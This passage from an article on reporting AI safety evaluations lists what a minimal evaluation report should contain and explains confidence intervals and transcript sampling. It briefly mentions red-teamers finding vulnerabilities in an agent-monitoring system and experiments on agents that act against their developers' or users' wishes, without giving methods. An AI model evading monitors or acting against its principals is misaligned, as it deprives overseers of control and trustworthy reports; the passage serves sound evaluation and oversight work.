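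The recording system itself needs testing. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 also found several.

### A minimal report for an evaluation

Most evaluators can't publish everything an incident investigator might want. The following items would still let a reader judge the result and let another team repeat the test:

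- **Runs:** the number of prompts or tasks, the number of runs of each, the rule for stopping, and any runs left out, with the reason.
- **Settings:** the temperature, top-p, token limits, system prompt, scaffold and tools, whether the agent could reach the internet, and any seeds.
- **Versions:** the exact model, grader, scaffold and test set, and the dates of the runs.
- **Intervals:** the number of events, a 95% interval for the event rate, and whether the interval applies to new prompts or only to reruns of the same ones.
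- **Grader disagreement:** how often the grader changes its verdict on the same transcript, and how often it disagrees with a human.
- **Transcripts:** all of them or, failing that, every transcript with an event and a random sample of the rest.

A report on five runs of each of the 200 prompts in the earlier example might state: "The model gave harmful answers in 100 of 1,000 runs (10%). The 95% interval is 7–13% for new prompts of this kind and 8.6–11.4% for a rerun of the same prompts. The grader changed its verdict on 12 of the 200 transcripts that it graded twice."

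Publishing every transcript is practical for some tests, as Anthropic did for a set of simulated experiments on agents that act against their developers' or users' wishes. When evaluators publish only a sample, they should draw it at random, preferably with a seed chosen by someone else, so that readers know they didn't pick the best or worst cases.

The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. By the 3/n bound, a reader who finds no mistakes in 100 random transcripts that the grader marked as safe can't rule out harmful answers in up to about 3% of such transcripts. An error of that size may be acceptable when the reported event rate is 10%, but not when it is 1 in 1,000.
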